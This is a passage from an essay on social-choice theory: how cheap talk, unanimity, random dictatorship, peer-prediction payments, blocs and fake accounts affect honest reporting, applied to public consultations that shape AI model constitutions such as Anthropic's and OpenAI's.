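If q is 0.5 and p is 0.8, these probabilities are 0.04 and 0.13. Austen-Smith and Feddersen assume that the two mistakes are equally bad, so the juror does better by telling the truth. A cautious juror with evidence of guilt faces the same choice in reverse. When p is 0.8, both types tell the truth as long as q is between about 0.36 and 0.64.

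*In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (Meirowitz 2007) finds a related condition, that honest talk is an equilibrium only if people of every type are optimistic that most of the group shares their type. This is easy to meet in a group of three, where each person needs only one other member to share their type, but much harder in a large group that knows it is split 60 to 40.

*Deliberation and Voting* (Odora, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about large electorates. In its model, one of two candidates is sometimes right for everybody, and at other times voters disagree because of their ideologies. If the electorate is large enough, honest talk is never an equilibrium under any voting rule. An earlier version (2021) concludes that honest talk therefore cannot help a large election choose both the right candidate when there is one and the majority's favourite when there isn't.

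A consultation on AI principles mixes facts and values in the same way. But the theorem shows only that somebody could gain by lying, and the gain may be small. In a large electorate, one person's remark, like one vote, will rarely change the result.

In Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model, when participants declare their interests before they speak, as people often think they should, everyone gains the knowledge that keeps participants from being honest. Listeners may still need these declarations, for instance to decide how far to trust a seller of climbing equipment who says climbing is safe.

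Random dictatorship encourages honest discussion somewhat better than majority voting does, but it doesn't guarantee it. If the jurors draw one of themselves to decide, a tough juror's lie has to persuade only the colleague who is drawn. The squares then disappear from the two probabilities above, and both types are honest when q is between about 0.24 and 0.76. But if everybody knows that the other two jurors are cautious, the tough juror still gains by lying about the evidence. Honest discussion therefore still depends on what the jurors know about one another, even though the draw makes their votes honest whatever the others do.

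### Why unanimity discourages honest talk

Suppose all three jurors must agree before the jury can convict. A tough juror with evidence of innocence can now gain by lying about it and risks nothing, even if nobody knows anyone else's type. If both colleagues turn out to have evidence of innocence too, the juror can still prevent a conviction by voting to acquit. If both have evidence of guilt and at least one is cautious, the lie secures the conviction.

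Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that this holds for groups of any size. Under unanimity, sharing all the evidence honestly is an equilibrium only if the members are certain to agree on the right decision once they know it all. If they are, honest sharing is also an equilibrium under every other threshold, so unanimity never has the advantage. The proof assumes that everyone agrees which way a piece of evidence points, but they may disagree about how strongly. People often see what they hope to see in evidence, which would make honest sharing even harder.

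This result is surprising because a unanimity requirement seems to force people to listen to one another. It also complicates the case for accepting a proposition only when everybody does. That rule is strategyproof when people's judgments are fixed, but if discussion can change them, it gives some people a reason to mislead the rest.

### When the voting rule stops mattering

In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) study which results can occur in equilibrium when voters can hold any kind of discussion, including several rounds and private messages. They prove that all threshold rules except those that require unanimity allow the same set of results. Unanimity rules allow only some of these results.

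Without discussion, the number of votes needed to convict can matter. In one example, four jurors each have evidence that is right three-quarters of the time. The first two want to convict if guilt is more than 40 per cent likely, and the other two if it is more than 60 per cent likely. If two votes are enough to convict, there is an equilibrium in which the first three jurors vote according to their evidence and the fourth always votes to acquit, so the jury convicts whenever at least two of the first three have evidence of guilt.

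If conviction requires three votes, the jury could get the same results only if the fourth juror always voted to convict. But when this juror has evidence of innocence, their vote matters only if exactly two of the other three have evidence of guilt. Guilt is then 50 per cent likely, which is too low for this juror to convict, so they would vote to acquit.

Discussion lets the jurors agree on a verdict before they all vote for it. No single vote can then change the result under either threshold, so no juror gains by voting differently. Each juror's incentive to be honest in the discussion depends on how the discussion leads to a verdict, not on how many votes the verdict needs.

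The argument also applies to choices between more than two options under any rule that gives nobody a veto, including plurality and the Borda rule. It does not apply to random dictatorship, because each vote always has some chance of deciding the result.

The theorem describes only what could happen, and a group could settle into a different equilibrium under each voting rule, so the choice among ordinary rules may still matter even when organisers allow free discussion. The theorem also doesn't establish that people are honest in any of these equilibria. In some, people vote for a verdict they dislike because their vote makes no difference. Gerardi and Yariv show that the result holds without such votes, provided that no juror wants the same verdict whatever the evidence. Courts try to exclude jurors like that, but a public consultation on AI has no such filter, and some participants will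 probably have made up their minds about a principle in advance.

### Evidence that others can check

The results about unanimity change when people can prove what they say. Mathis (2011) extended Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model by letting members produce verifiable evidence, which reversed both of their conclusions. Unanimity became the only rule that always leads people to share everything, and uncertainty about other members' preferences generally prevented full sharing. Jackson and Tan (2013), in *Deliberation, disclosure of information, and voting*, study experts who can hide evidence but cannot lie about it, and also find that unanimity can lead them to reveal more than majority voting does.

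The jury example suggests a likely reason. A tough juror can no longer invent evidence of guilt and can only stay silent about evidence of innocence. Under unanimity, cautious jurors can treat silence as a sign of evidence of innocence and refuse to convict. A cautious juror might want to hide evidence of guilt but doesn't need to, because their own vote can block a conviction. Under majority voting, both types may have something to hide, so jurors who don't know each other's types can't tell what a colleague's silence means.

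Organisers could use this for factual claims. A participant who says that information about climbing is dangerous can show the others accident figures, and somebody can check them. But participants cannot prove that they sincerely believe adults may judge their own risks, so discussion of proposition (a) remains cheap talk.

Having to give reasons might still restrain people. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2002) separates three kinds of agreement that discussion might produce. People may come to want the same outcome, or to hold the same beliefs about what each choice would do. They may also accept a decision because they have no publicly acceptable argument against it, as when a juror privately believes the defendant did it but agrees that the admissible evidence falls short.

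Austen-Smith and Feddersen doubt that a consultation achieves much by accepting only arguments about the common good. An openly selfish argument would rarely persuade anyone, and a selfish person can always find an argument about the common good. The equipment seller, who wants the assistant to omit warnings because they hurt sales, would say that the activity is safer than people think. The requirement therefore helps mainly by pushing people towards claims that others can check.

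### Changing what people want

Discussion can also change people's preferences. Suppose three people must choose between three policies for questions about climbing without a rope: the assistant answers freely, answers with a warning, or refuses. They rank the policies like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Answer freely | Warn | Refuse |
| Ben | Warn | Refuse | Answer freely |
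| Cleo | Refuse | Answer freely | Warn |

Majorities of two to one prefer answering freely to warning, warning to refusing, and refusing to answering freely. Every policy loses to another.

The policies, from least to most cautious, are answering freely, warning and refusing. A person's preferences are single-peaked on this order if they like a policy less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Ana's and Ben's preferences are single-peaked, but Cleo's are not. She ranks refusing first and warning last, even though warning is closer to refusing than answering freely is. Perhaps she finds warnings patronising. If discussion persuaded her to judge the policies by caution alone, she would rank warning second, and warning would then beat both other policies.

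When one order fits everybody, the group can ask each person for their favourite and adopt the median. As with numerical ratings, no lie can bring the median closer to the liar's favourite. But someone whose ranking doesn't fit the order may gain by lying. With Cleo's original ranking, if everyone reports honestly, the median is warning, which is the result she likes least. If she claims to favour answering freely, that becomes the median, and she prefers it to warning.

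In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) explain how discussion could produce the pattern. People discussing energy might notice that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. If they agree that the choice is about cost against pollution, they can place the options in the same order and rank them by distance from their favourite, even if they disagree about which is best. People might also reach the pattern without much thought, by copying the rankings of politicians they support.

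To test this, List and colleagues used data from deliberative polls, in which researchers interview a random sample of the public, bring them together for a weekend, and interview them again at the end. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and question competing experts.

The study measures how close a group is to single-peakedness by the largest share of its members who fit a single order. With three options and no ties, four of the six possible rankings fit any given order, so at least two-thirds of a group always fit some order. A group choosing between three policies could score 0.67 even if its opinions had no structure. The minimum falls to one-third with four options and two-fifteenths with five.

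The share rose after discussion, especially on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have learned more. People did not generally come to agree more about which option was best, so growing agreement does not explain the increase. The link with learning suggests that many participants were thinking about the options in a more similar way, not only following politicians.

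Most of the public is probably unfamiliar with detailed AI principles, so they would be among the issues where discussion helps most. List and colleagues also expected a larger effect where the options have a natural order, as the three climbing policies do. Rival lists of principles that differ on privacy, political balance and risk at once have a less obvious order.

A higher share makes a voting cycle less likely, but the median is strategyproof only if everyone fits the same order. Even one voter like Cleo can have a reason to lie. *Deliberative Democracy and Incompatibilities of Choice Norms* also finds it promising that discussion moves preferences towards single-peakedness, but less plausible that discussion solves strategic voting.

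Some models of how discussion changes minds leave out incentives. In *Unleashing the transformative power of deliberation with contextual citizens*, participants consider an issue from one another's perspectives and update their opinions. The model assumes that they follow the recommendations of a well-meaning facilitator. This may describe some citizens' meetings fairly well, but the model cannot show whether people would do better by only pretending to change their minds.

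### Many linked propositions

The evidence from deliberative polls concerns choices between a few options. For a list of linked propositions, the corresponding condition is that the participants can be ordered on a line so that each proposition's supporters are all on one side of its opponents. With an odd number of participants, the majority judgments on each proposition then match the judgments of the middle person, so they are consistent and non-manipulable. Discussion that produced this pattern would therefore solve the whole problem without a lottery or payment.

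In the original vote on (a), (b) and (c), persons 2 and 3 agree that the assistant should give a warning, but for different reasons. Person 2 rejects (b) and person 3 rejects (a). If person 3 came to share person 2's reasons, the group would accept (a) and reject (b) and (c), which is consistent. The discussion would therefore have to get people to agree on their reasons, even where they already agreed on the conclusion.

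This condition becomes much harder to meet as the list of propositions grows. From one end of the line to the other, the judgment on each proposition can switch between yes and no only once. Ten propositions therefore allow at most ten switches, and so at most 11 different judgment sets among all the participants, compared with 1,024 possible sets if the propositions are logically independent. People who differ on several unrelated values will not fit this pattern, however well they understand one another. Organisers might do better to divide a long list into short groups of related propositions and discuss each group separately, as long as no proposition in one group depends on another group.

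### What people do in laboratories

People in committee experiments are much more honest than these models predict. In a 2011 study, Goeree and Yariv let participants with private and sometimes conflicting preferences chat freely before voting. Most told the truth and then voted with the majority of the reported evidence. The choice of voting rule made little difference, as Gerardi and Yariv's theorem suggests.

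Free conversation and uncertainty about what others want may each encourage honesty, so Le Quement and Marcin (2017) removed both in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*. They had 384 students in Bonn play 20 rounds in groups of three, under four conditions. Each group had to decide by majority vote whether a hidden jar was red or blue. In the condition closest to the jury, each member privately saw one ball, which matched the jar's colour 70 per cent of the time, and sent the others a one-word message, "red" or "blue".

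Members who leaned towards red earned 160 units if the group correctly chose red, 40 if it correctly chose blue and 10 if it was wrong. For members who leaned towards blue, the first two figures were reversed. Everyone knew how many members leaned each way. With these payments, a member leaning towards blue should have the cautious juror's standard and want to choose red only if all three balls are red. A member leaning towards red should have the tough juror's standard and want to choose red if at least one ball is red.

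In this setting, 82 per cent of participants consistently told the truth, although theory predicts that honest communication will fail. They usually followed the majority of messages, even when their own payments favoured the other colour. The remaining 18 per cent consistently lied when they saw a ball of the colour they were biased against, and they voted more often for the colour that paid them best.

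The liars gained little. Suppose a member leaning towards red sees a blue ball, and the others report honestly and vote with the majority of messages. Lying changes the result when the others have one ball of each colour, which happens 42 per cent of the time. In those cases, it raises the member's expected payment from 31 units to 55. Averaged over all cases, lying gains about 10 units, or 7 euro cents. Many people may prefer honesty to such a small gain, but someone who cares deeply about how AI systems behave could have much more at stake.

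Le Quement and Marcin think participants are honest because most of them don't work out how to use a lie. If so, a campaign could work this out and tell its members what to say.

*Why Do Committees Work?* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2023) offers another explanation, that people overreact to the newest information. Those who are too sure of what their own evidence shows see more reason to report it truthfully. In the experiment, participants correctly estimated how honest the others were, which suggests that they understood the situation fairly well. They also gave up extra money to vote with the majority of messages, which a dislike of lying cannot explain, since a vote isn't a lie. A standard model with random errors explained about 40 per cent of the behaviour, and allowing for overreaction raised this to 87 per cent. If this explanation is right, the honesty could last, because people find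 it hard to learn how much a piece of evidence should count.

Honest discussion can make groups more or less accurate. *Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) reports an experiment in which small groups judged whether politically relevant statements were true. Discussion improved their accuracy when individuals were likely to be wrong, but reduced it when they were likely to be right. Organisers usually can't tell in advance which case they face.

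### When the vote itself carries a reward

Austen-Smith and Feddersen's criticism of unanimity assumes that people care only about the group's decision. Sometimes people also care about their own votes. A member of a drug approval committee, for example, may want to avoid blame for supporting a drug that turns out to be harmful.

*A rationale for unanimity in committees* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2017) shows that such motives can reverse the ranking of the two rules. In its experiment, everyone earned the same amount if the group chose correctly, but each person also earned a bonus for voting red, whatever the group decided. Under majority rule, a member could report evidence for blue, leave the others to vote blue, and collect the bonus by voting red. Between 20 and 26 per cent of participants did this. When blue required a unanimous vote, everyone had to give up the bonus for blue to win,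 and the estimated share of such free-riders was zero. Participants were also more truthful under unanimity, paid more attention to one another's messages and made better decisions.

The rule that encourages honest discussion therefore depends on the participants' motives. Unanimity may suit a panel whose members want the same thing but are each reluctant to be seen supporting it. It is much less suitable for a panel with conflicting aims. If members are reluctant only because they fear blame, a secret ballot might be a simpler solution.

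### Talking in front of an audience

Organisers often publish a panel's discussion to show how it reached its decision, but this means the speakers are addressing the public as well as each other. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2016) study two-member committees whose members want outsiders to think them competent. Some members know the right answer, while the others have evidence that points to it with probability σ. A change from the status quo requires both votes.

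In private, members admit how much they know, and the committee follows whoever is better informed. In public, members don't want to admit uncertainty, and they refuse to change their minds because doing so would show that they hadn't known the answer. Suppose half of all members know the answer and the rest are right 60 per cent of the time. By the paper's formulas, a committee that meets in private makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time. In public, the average error rate doubles to 20 per cent, because the committee wrongly keeps the status quo in 36 per cent of the cases where it should change and wrongly changes in 4 per cent of the cases where it should not.

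Laboratory committees also made more mistakes in public than in private, although people were more honest in public than the theory predicts. When only the votes were published and the discussion was kept secret, error rates were about as high as when everything was public, though Fehrler and Hughes had expected that publishing only the votes would do no harm.

The members of these committees cared about their reputations, not the decision. That may describe experts or representatives of companies and campaign groups better than ordinary members of the public, whom outsiders are unlikely to judge on their competence. Still, the experiment gives reason not to rely on publicity to keep people honest. Having to defend a position in public may make it harder for people to lie about it, but also harder for them to abandon it after hearing a good argument.

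### Group statements chosen by software

Thousands of people cannot all talk to one another, so some organisers use software to find positions that many participants share. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) review the main approaches in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. On platforms such as Polis, participants submit statements in their own words and rate those of others. The software groups participants with similar ratings, then identifies statements supported by people whose ratings otherwise differ.

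This rewards common ground, but it also gives people a reason to misreport. A participant's ratings of other statements determine which camp they seem to belong to, and so how much their support for a given statement counts. Suppose the software accepts a statement only if a majority in each of two camps supports it. All five members of the first camp support the statement, but only one of the three members of the second does, so it fails. If two people from the first camp copy the second camp's ratings on all the other statements, the software will place them in the second camp. That camp then seems to have five members, three of whom support the statement, and it passes. The rule is open to manipulation because the result on one statement depends on people's ratings of others, which violates Dietrich and List's independence condition.

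Newer systems use language models (Fish et al. 2023 and Tessler et al. 2024, cited in Revel and Pénigaud). Participants explain their opinions in ordinary language, and a model drafts several statements that might represent the group. A model also predicts how each person would rate every draft, based on their earlier answers, and the system uses these predictions to choose a statement.

Whether people gain by exaggerating depends on how the system combines the predictions. If it chooses the draft with the highest average predicted rating, people gain by describing mild objections as severe, as they do whenever a group averages its answers. If it uses only the order in which each person would rank the drafts, strong language matters only if it changes that order. People who want one draft to win can still write as though they strongly objected to its closest rival, just as supporters of blue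 could defeat red under the Borda rule by ranking green above it.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when three or more drafts could win, any ranking rule without chance, except a dictatorship, sometimes rewards people for misrepresenting their preferences. The theorem applies if participants can lead the model to predict any ranking they like. In practice, they may not know what the model will predict from their words, which makes lying riskier. The model may also get honest people's preferences wrong, and someone who expects this may exaggerate to be understood.

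Organisers could reduce the problem by letting participants vote directly on the finished drafts. With two drafts, nobody has a reason to lie in a majority vote. People could still slant what they write to influence which two drafts reach the vote, but they could no longer change the final choice by misleading the model about their preferences.

Revel and Pénigaud argue that such statements should help people understand one another and should not settle binding decisions. This limit would also leave participants with less to gain from misleading the system. Participants would have much more to gain if a developer trained a model on the winning statement.

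## Robustness in public consultations on AI values

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has already trained an experimental model on principles chosen by the public. It ran the consultation in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, on the Polis platform. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the steps:

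1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave. The organisers wrote 21 statements to start with, and took seven of them from ideas in Anthropic's own constitution.
3. After 30 votes, participants could add statements. They submitted 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.
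4. Moderators removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant and unintelligible statements, which left 275.
5. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar votes. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed, multiplied by the share of the second.
6. The organisers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
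7. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723. A statement that 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed with would have scored 0.72, just too low to be included.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public constitution shared about half its ideas with the company's own. The model trained on the public constitution did as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

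OpenAI took a different approach with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings, rather than voting on principles. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and language models drafted changes to the Spec. OpenAI's staff then adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest.

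Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the newest exercise, which consists of talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These talks involve no vote either, but they might influence Claude's constitution. According to Scientific American, one participant raised "a question of what do we do with this information".

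### What the current documents rest on

Anthropic staff wrote the constitution that the company published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors and thanks external reviewers. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* adds that experts in law, psychology and philosophy helped. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on what it wants Claude to be.

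OpenAI's staff also write the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that people from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one source of changes, alongside problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products.

Neither document is based on a public vote, so nobody has yet had a binding vote to manipulate. Estimates of how well the methods in the earlier sections would resist manipulation in such a vote therefore rely partly on calculation.

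### Where false reports could enter

The first opportunity for manipulation is recruitment. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of its 2023 exercise, reproduces the two screening questions, which asked what people had recently discussed with friends or family and what news they had read. People qualified if they chose generative AI both times. Someone who clicked at random would have passed about 1 time in 30, if each question allowed one answer. But a person, or a language model filling in surveys, could pass by guessing the topic and lying.

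When participants propose statements, they can submit the same idea many times in different words. Moderators can remove most of the advantage of doing this by merging duplicates. A participant could also propose an extreme version of a rival's idea to make the rival look unreasonable.

The voting stage gave participants two reasons to misreport their views. First, as described earlier, people can copy another group's votes so that the software counts them as members of it. Second, there was room for only 95 ideas, so someone who mildly supported one statement could vote against it to make room for another. A fixed pass mark would have removed this second incentive. The organisers seem to have set the limit after the vote, so participants could hardly have planned around it, but participants in a repeat could.

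In OpenAI's survey, people could exaggerate their objections, much as labelers can in RLHF. It would be hard to know whether exaggerating helped, because no fixed rule connected the rankings to the final text.

Editing can introduce wording that no participant chose. Anthropic merged three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination into one principle. If 80 per cent of people agree with each of three statements, as few as 40 per cent may agree with all three. Rewording matters too. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose between responses according to 185 principles. The model's choices were closer to people's own when principles were worded positively (choose the "most reliable" response) than when they were worded negatively (choose the "least unreliable"). But models trained on a constitution followed the negatively worded principles better.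 An editor who changes "avoid bias" to "be fair" may change how the model behaves, even if every voter would accept either wording.

Neither company reported strategic answers, but this is weak evidence that there were none. Huang and colleagues describe no test for them in the main text of their paper, and OpenAI doesn't mention them among its survey's limitations. Anthropic did see confused participants, who submitted rambling, off-topic text in pilots without the screening questions. The company removed "invalid participants" from the final data and published the data from before and after the removal, so other researchers could look for suspicious patterns, such as many accounts with identical votes.

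### People with a stake in the result

Payments for honesty work only if they outweigh what a participant could gain by changing the result. In the 90/60 example, lying under the Bayesian truth serum lowers a disapprover's score by about 0.30 units. At £1 a unit and a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing the result, lying is worthwhile for anyone who values the change at more than about £300. Many members of the public wouldn't value it that highly, but a campaigner or a company that sells climbing equipment might.

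Defenders of plain voting can reply that such a small chance of affecting the outcome also weakens the motive to lie when there are no payments. Someone who values the change at £300 would gain 30p on average from a lie, and many people would not bother to lie for that. I have found no good defence of the payments against this objection.

At this rate, they deter only lies worth less than 30p to the liar, so they will not deter people who stand to gain thousands by lying.

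The chance of changing a result can also be much higher than 1 in 1,000. In Anthropic's exercise, each participant saw only some of the statements, so the 275 left after moderation received at most about 139 votes each on average. If the two groups were of equal size, one person switching from "disagree" to "agree" would have moved a statement's score by about 0.012. Half the statements scored between 0.70 and 0.96. If those scores were evenly spread, a single vote would have moved a statement across the cut-off about 1 time in 40. This is a rough estimate, but at that rate lying would benefit anyone who valued the change at more than about £12.

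Organisers could raise the payments. They would have to pay £100 a unit to deter someone who values a change at £30,000 and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing it. Ensuring that nobody lost money on the information score would cost about £88 per person on average, or £88,000 for one question put to 1,000 people.

Random dictatorship needs no payments, but it would not make the equipment seller honest. Among 1,000 participants, the seller's report has a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming the group's decision, however lopsided opinion is. This fixed chance also makes reports worth buying, because a company that valued the result at £1 million could pay participants just under £1,000 each for their reports and still come out ahead on average. In a majority vote that isn't close, it would gain nothing by buying a few votes.

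Discussion gives the seller more reach, since a misleading claim that persuades nine other people at a table changes ten votes instead of one.

### Blocs and fake participants

A campaign that tells its members how to answer doesn't face the long odds of a single voter. The effect of a bloc of 5 per cent depends on the procedure:

| Procedure | What the bloc can do |
|---|---|
| One draw for the whole document | Has a 5% chance of writing all of it |
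| A new draw for each query | Settles about 5% of the answers |
| Majority vote by three people drawn by lot | Has a 0.7% chance of holding a majority |
| Majority vote by everyone | Changes the result only if the others split more closely than 52.6 to 47.4 |

Repeating the draw for each query avoids the small chance of a takeover, but it guarantees the bloc some influence. This matters most for dangerous requests. If the bloc wants the model to answer a question that everyone else wants it to refuse, a user who asks 14 times has a better than even chance of getting the answer at least once. Under a majority vote, the model would refuse every time. The panel of three reduces the risk of a takeover, though its members have more to gain from voting strategically than voters in a large electorate do.

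A bloc of real people with a sincere view is entitled to some influence, but fake accounts are not. Strategyproofness does not protect against fake accounts, because it concerns false answers from real people. If 53 fake accounts joined 1,002 real participants, their owner would have a 5 per cent chance of winning the draw. Each further account would add to that chance, whereas extra votes in a majority vote change the outcome only if the result is close.

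The scoring rule in Anthropic's exercise was meant to protect minorities, but it can also give a bloc a veto. Suppose the software divides 1,000 people into groups of 900 and 100, and a bloc of 50 gets into the smaller group. If the bloc rejects a statement that all 950 other people accept, the score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, below the cut-off of 0.723.

Peer prediction can even pay a bloc for its coordination. Under the payment with a bonus and a penalty, people who all follow the same irrelevant signal earn 0.5 per question, compared with 0.045 for honest people in the 90/60 example. A campaign can supply such a signal by giving its members a list of principles to approve, which covers half of those in the consultation and has nothing to do with how popular they are. Members earn 0.5 when the organisers pair them with each other, but nothing on average when paired with an honest outsider. If the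 bloc makes up a share b of participants, its members average

0.5 × b

This exceeds 0.045 once the bloc is larger than 9 per cent. Each member of a 5 per cent bloc earns 0.025 instead of 0.045, so at £1 a unit, following the campaign costs them 2p a question.

Fake accounts can also distort the truth serum through their predictions. If 2 per cent of accounts predict that only one person in a billion will disapprove, the collective prediction of disapproval falls by about a third. Disapproval then looks more surprising than it is, and its information score rises by about 0.39. People who approve would previously have lost about 0.35 by claiming to disapprove, but would now gain slightly. The fake accounts get very negative scores, but nobody can collect the money from them. Organisers can largely prevent the distortion by refusing predictions below 1 per cent, which cuts the rise to about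 0.07.

If participants in a discussion are seated at random at tables of ten, a bloc of 5 per cent would have at least one member at about 40 per cent of the tables. Meeting in person at least makes it harder to bring in fake participants, whereas in a written online discussion one person with a language model can take part under many names.

The best defence against organised campaigns is probably to draw participants at random from a reliable list of the population, so that campaign members make up roughly the same share of the consultation as of the population. If anyone can sign up, a campaign that brings 2,000 people to a consultation with 1,000 other participants will have two-thirds of the votes, and no scoring rule can correct that.

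### Participants who start from different beliefs

The truth serum's assumption of a common prior is hard to believe of OpenAI's participants, who came originally from more than 50 countries.

Suppose a disapprover thinks the approval rate is probably 60 per cent and possibly 90, but most other participants come from places where people expect 50 per cent. The disapprover knows this and thinks they are wrong. The disapprover therefore expects approval to look surprisingly common, and expects a score of about +0.26 for falsely approving and −0.50 for telling the truth. If others instead overestimated approval, approvers would have a reason to lie.

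People who don't notice the difference have no such reason, because they assume everyone else predicts as they do. Their scores would still depend partly on how well people from other countries guessed. After a few rounds of payments, some of them would probably notice.

The payment with a bonus and a penalty requires no predictions, but it can fail when cultures disagree. Suppose 80 per cent of people in one country approve of each principle in half the list, 20 per cent approve of each of the rest, and these percentages are reversed in another country. Honest people gain an average of 0.18 per question when their peer comes from the same country and lose an average of 0.18 when the peer comes from the other.

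Organisers could compare people only with others from their own country. With 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, the other countries would have an average of 37 each. Some methods designed for small groups would work with so few. But countries contain their own divisions, and a religious minority may differ more from its neighbours than those neighbours differ from people abroad. The organisers would have to decide which differences should define the groups, and a participant could gain by claiming to belong to a different one.

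Random dictatorship does not depend on what people believe about one another, but it has the drawback of applying one person's judgments everywhere. In a sample like OpenAI's, there is about a one-in-three chance that someone living in the US would decide how the model behaves in Kenya and Japan. A separate draw in each country would avoid this if the developer were willing to offer different defaults, which OpenAI mentions as a possibility for future work.

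Discussion might bring people's expectations closer together if they can follow it. OpenAI required participants to read English, although they could write explanations in their own languages. The jury models also assume that everybody agrees on which conclusion a piece of evidence supports. People from different traditions may disagree, for instance, about whether a rise in climbing shows recklessness or freedom.

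### Who sets the questions

Even if every participant is real, independent and honest, the organisers can influence the result by choosing which questions to ask. For the original three people, the possible questions are whether adults may judge their own risks (a), whether the information is safe (b), and whether the assistant should answer without a warning (c). An organiser who wants no warnings can put only (a) and (b) to a majority vote. Both pass, and (c) follows from them. If the organiser wants warnings instead, they can put only (c) to the vote, and it fails.

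Honest answers may make this easier, because an organiser who knows what people sincerely think can work out which questions will produce the desired result. Random dictatorship prevents this trick, since (c) has a one-in-three chance of passing whichever questions are on the ballot. It doesn't help if the organiser leaves a question out.

Both companies had much of this power. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses that people ranked, and it acknowledges that the choice of prompts shaped the feedback. It didn't ask participants whether they supported the final changes. Anthropic let people propose statements, which is more open, but the Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which ones to remove. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that a model could not do this. It also removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using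 AI. The length of Anthropic's existing constitution determined how many of the public's ideas could be included.

The public also had no say in what the model should do when principles conflict. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, and note that they need much more human input. For example, someone could get a principle about free speech adopted, but the model could still set it aside whenever it conflicted with one about avoiding offence.

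Participants could take over some of these decisions. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that collective choices arise throughout development, from whether to build a system to what data and objectives to use. They propose settling questions about the process itself democratically, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts. But somebody must still choose the council's members, its experts and its first agenda. A more modest step would be to publish every rejected statement with the reason for its rejection, and let participants vote to restore some of them.

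Developers still control the agenda after a public vote, because they keep revising these documents. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that it is far too early for Anthropic to make its constitution hard to amend, since circumstances will change quickly. This is sensible for a document written by a company's staff, but if the public had voted on the principles, the same freedom to amend would let the developer replace them at the next revision without asking anyone.

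## What each method costs in legitimacy

When a public vote decides how an AI model behaves, the developer applies the result even to participants who voted against it. A procedure has legitimacy if it gives people, especially those who lost, a reason to accept its result. Honest reports aren't enough to secure this, because organisers could collect sincere judgments and then combine them by a rule that most participants find absurd.

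Whether the losers have such a reason depends largely on four standards:

- *Equal say*: no participant's report counts for more than another's.
- *A rule people can check*: participants can understand how the reports led to the result, and can confirm that the organisers followed the rule.
- *Reasons for the losers*: the organisers can tell them something in favour of the result.
- *Someone answerable*: people can question a particular person or body about the result and ask for a correction.

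Manipulation violates equal say by giving people who know how to exploit a rule more influence than people who simply answer the question. This is a reason to use any of the three remedies, but each also makes a consultation worse by at least one of the standards.

### The case for drawing lots

*Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar 1984) is the best-known defence of deciding by random ballot. Amar is concerned about groups that almost always lose. Majority rule seems fair partly because each vote produces more winners than losers, and because groups can trade support so that everyone wins sometimes. This defence of majority rule fails if the same people lose every time. Amar's examples include libertarians and socialists, who win few seats in American legislatures, as well as racial minorities and the poor.

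Amar proposed the lottery only for electing representatives. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders, 2010) extends it to direct decisions. Saunders defines political equality as equal influence, or an equal chance of influence, over the group's decisions. The lottery meets this definition, so political equality doesn't require majority rule. Under majority rule, a permanent minority may have no influence, which Saunders thinks can be undemocratic as well as unjust. Saunders argues only that majority rule needs a defence beyond political equality, not that the lottery is the best way to make any particular decision.

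Suppose 30 per cent of participants disagree with the rest on ten separate questions. Under majority rule they lose all ten. If a new participant is drawn at random to decide each question, they win three on average and lose all ten less than 3 per cent of the time. But if the organisers draw one participant to settle a whole list of principles, the minority has a 30 per cent chance of winning everything and otherwise wins nothing. The argument about permanent defeat therefore gives good support to repeated draws but rather little to a single draw.

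In *Lottery Voting*, Amar (1995) also relies on repetition, allowing that a draw may give an odd result in one district but expecting the oddities to average out across a legislature. According to the 1984 article, the method is workable only for choosing representatives, who then make the policy decisions. Someone with extreme views who wins a seat still has to persuade the other members, a check that is missing when one participant's report becomes an AI constitution.

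### When the draw picks a fringe view

If one person in a group of 1,000 thinks an assistant should help anyone who wants to poison a reservoir, that view has a 1 in 1,000 chance of binding everybody under random dictatorship and no chance under majority rule.

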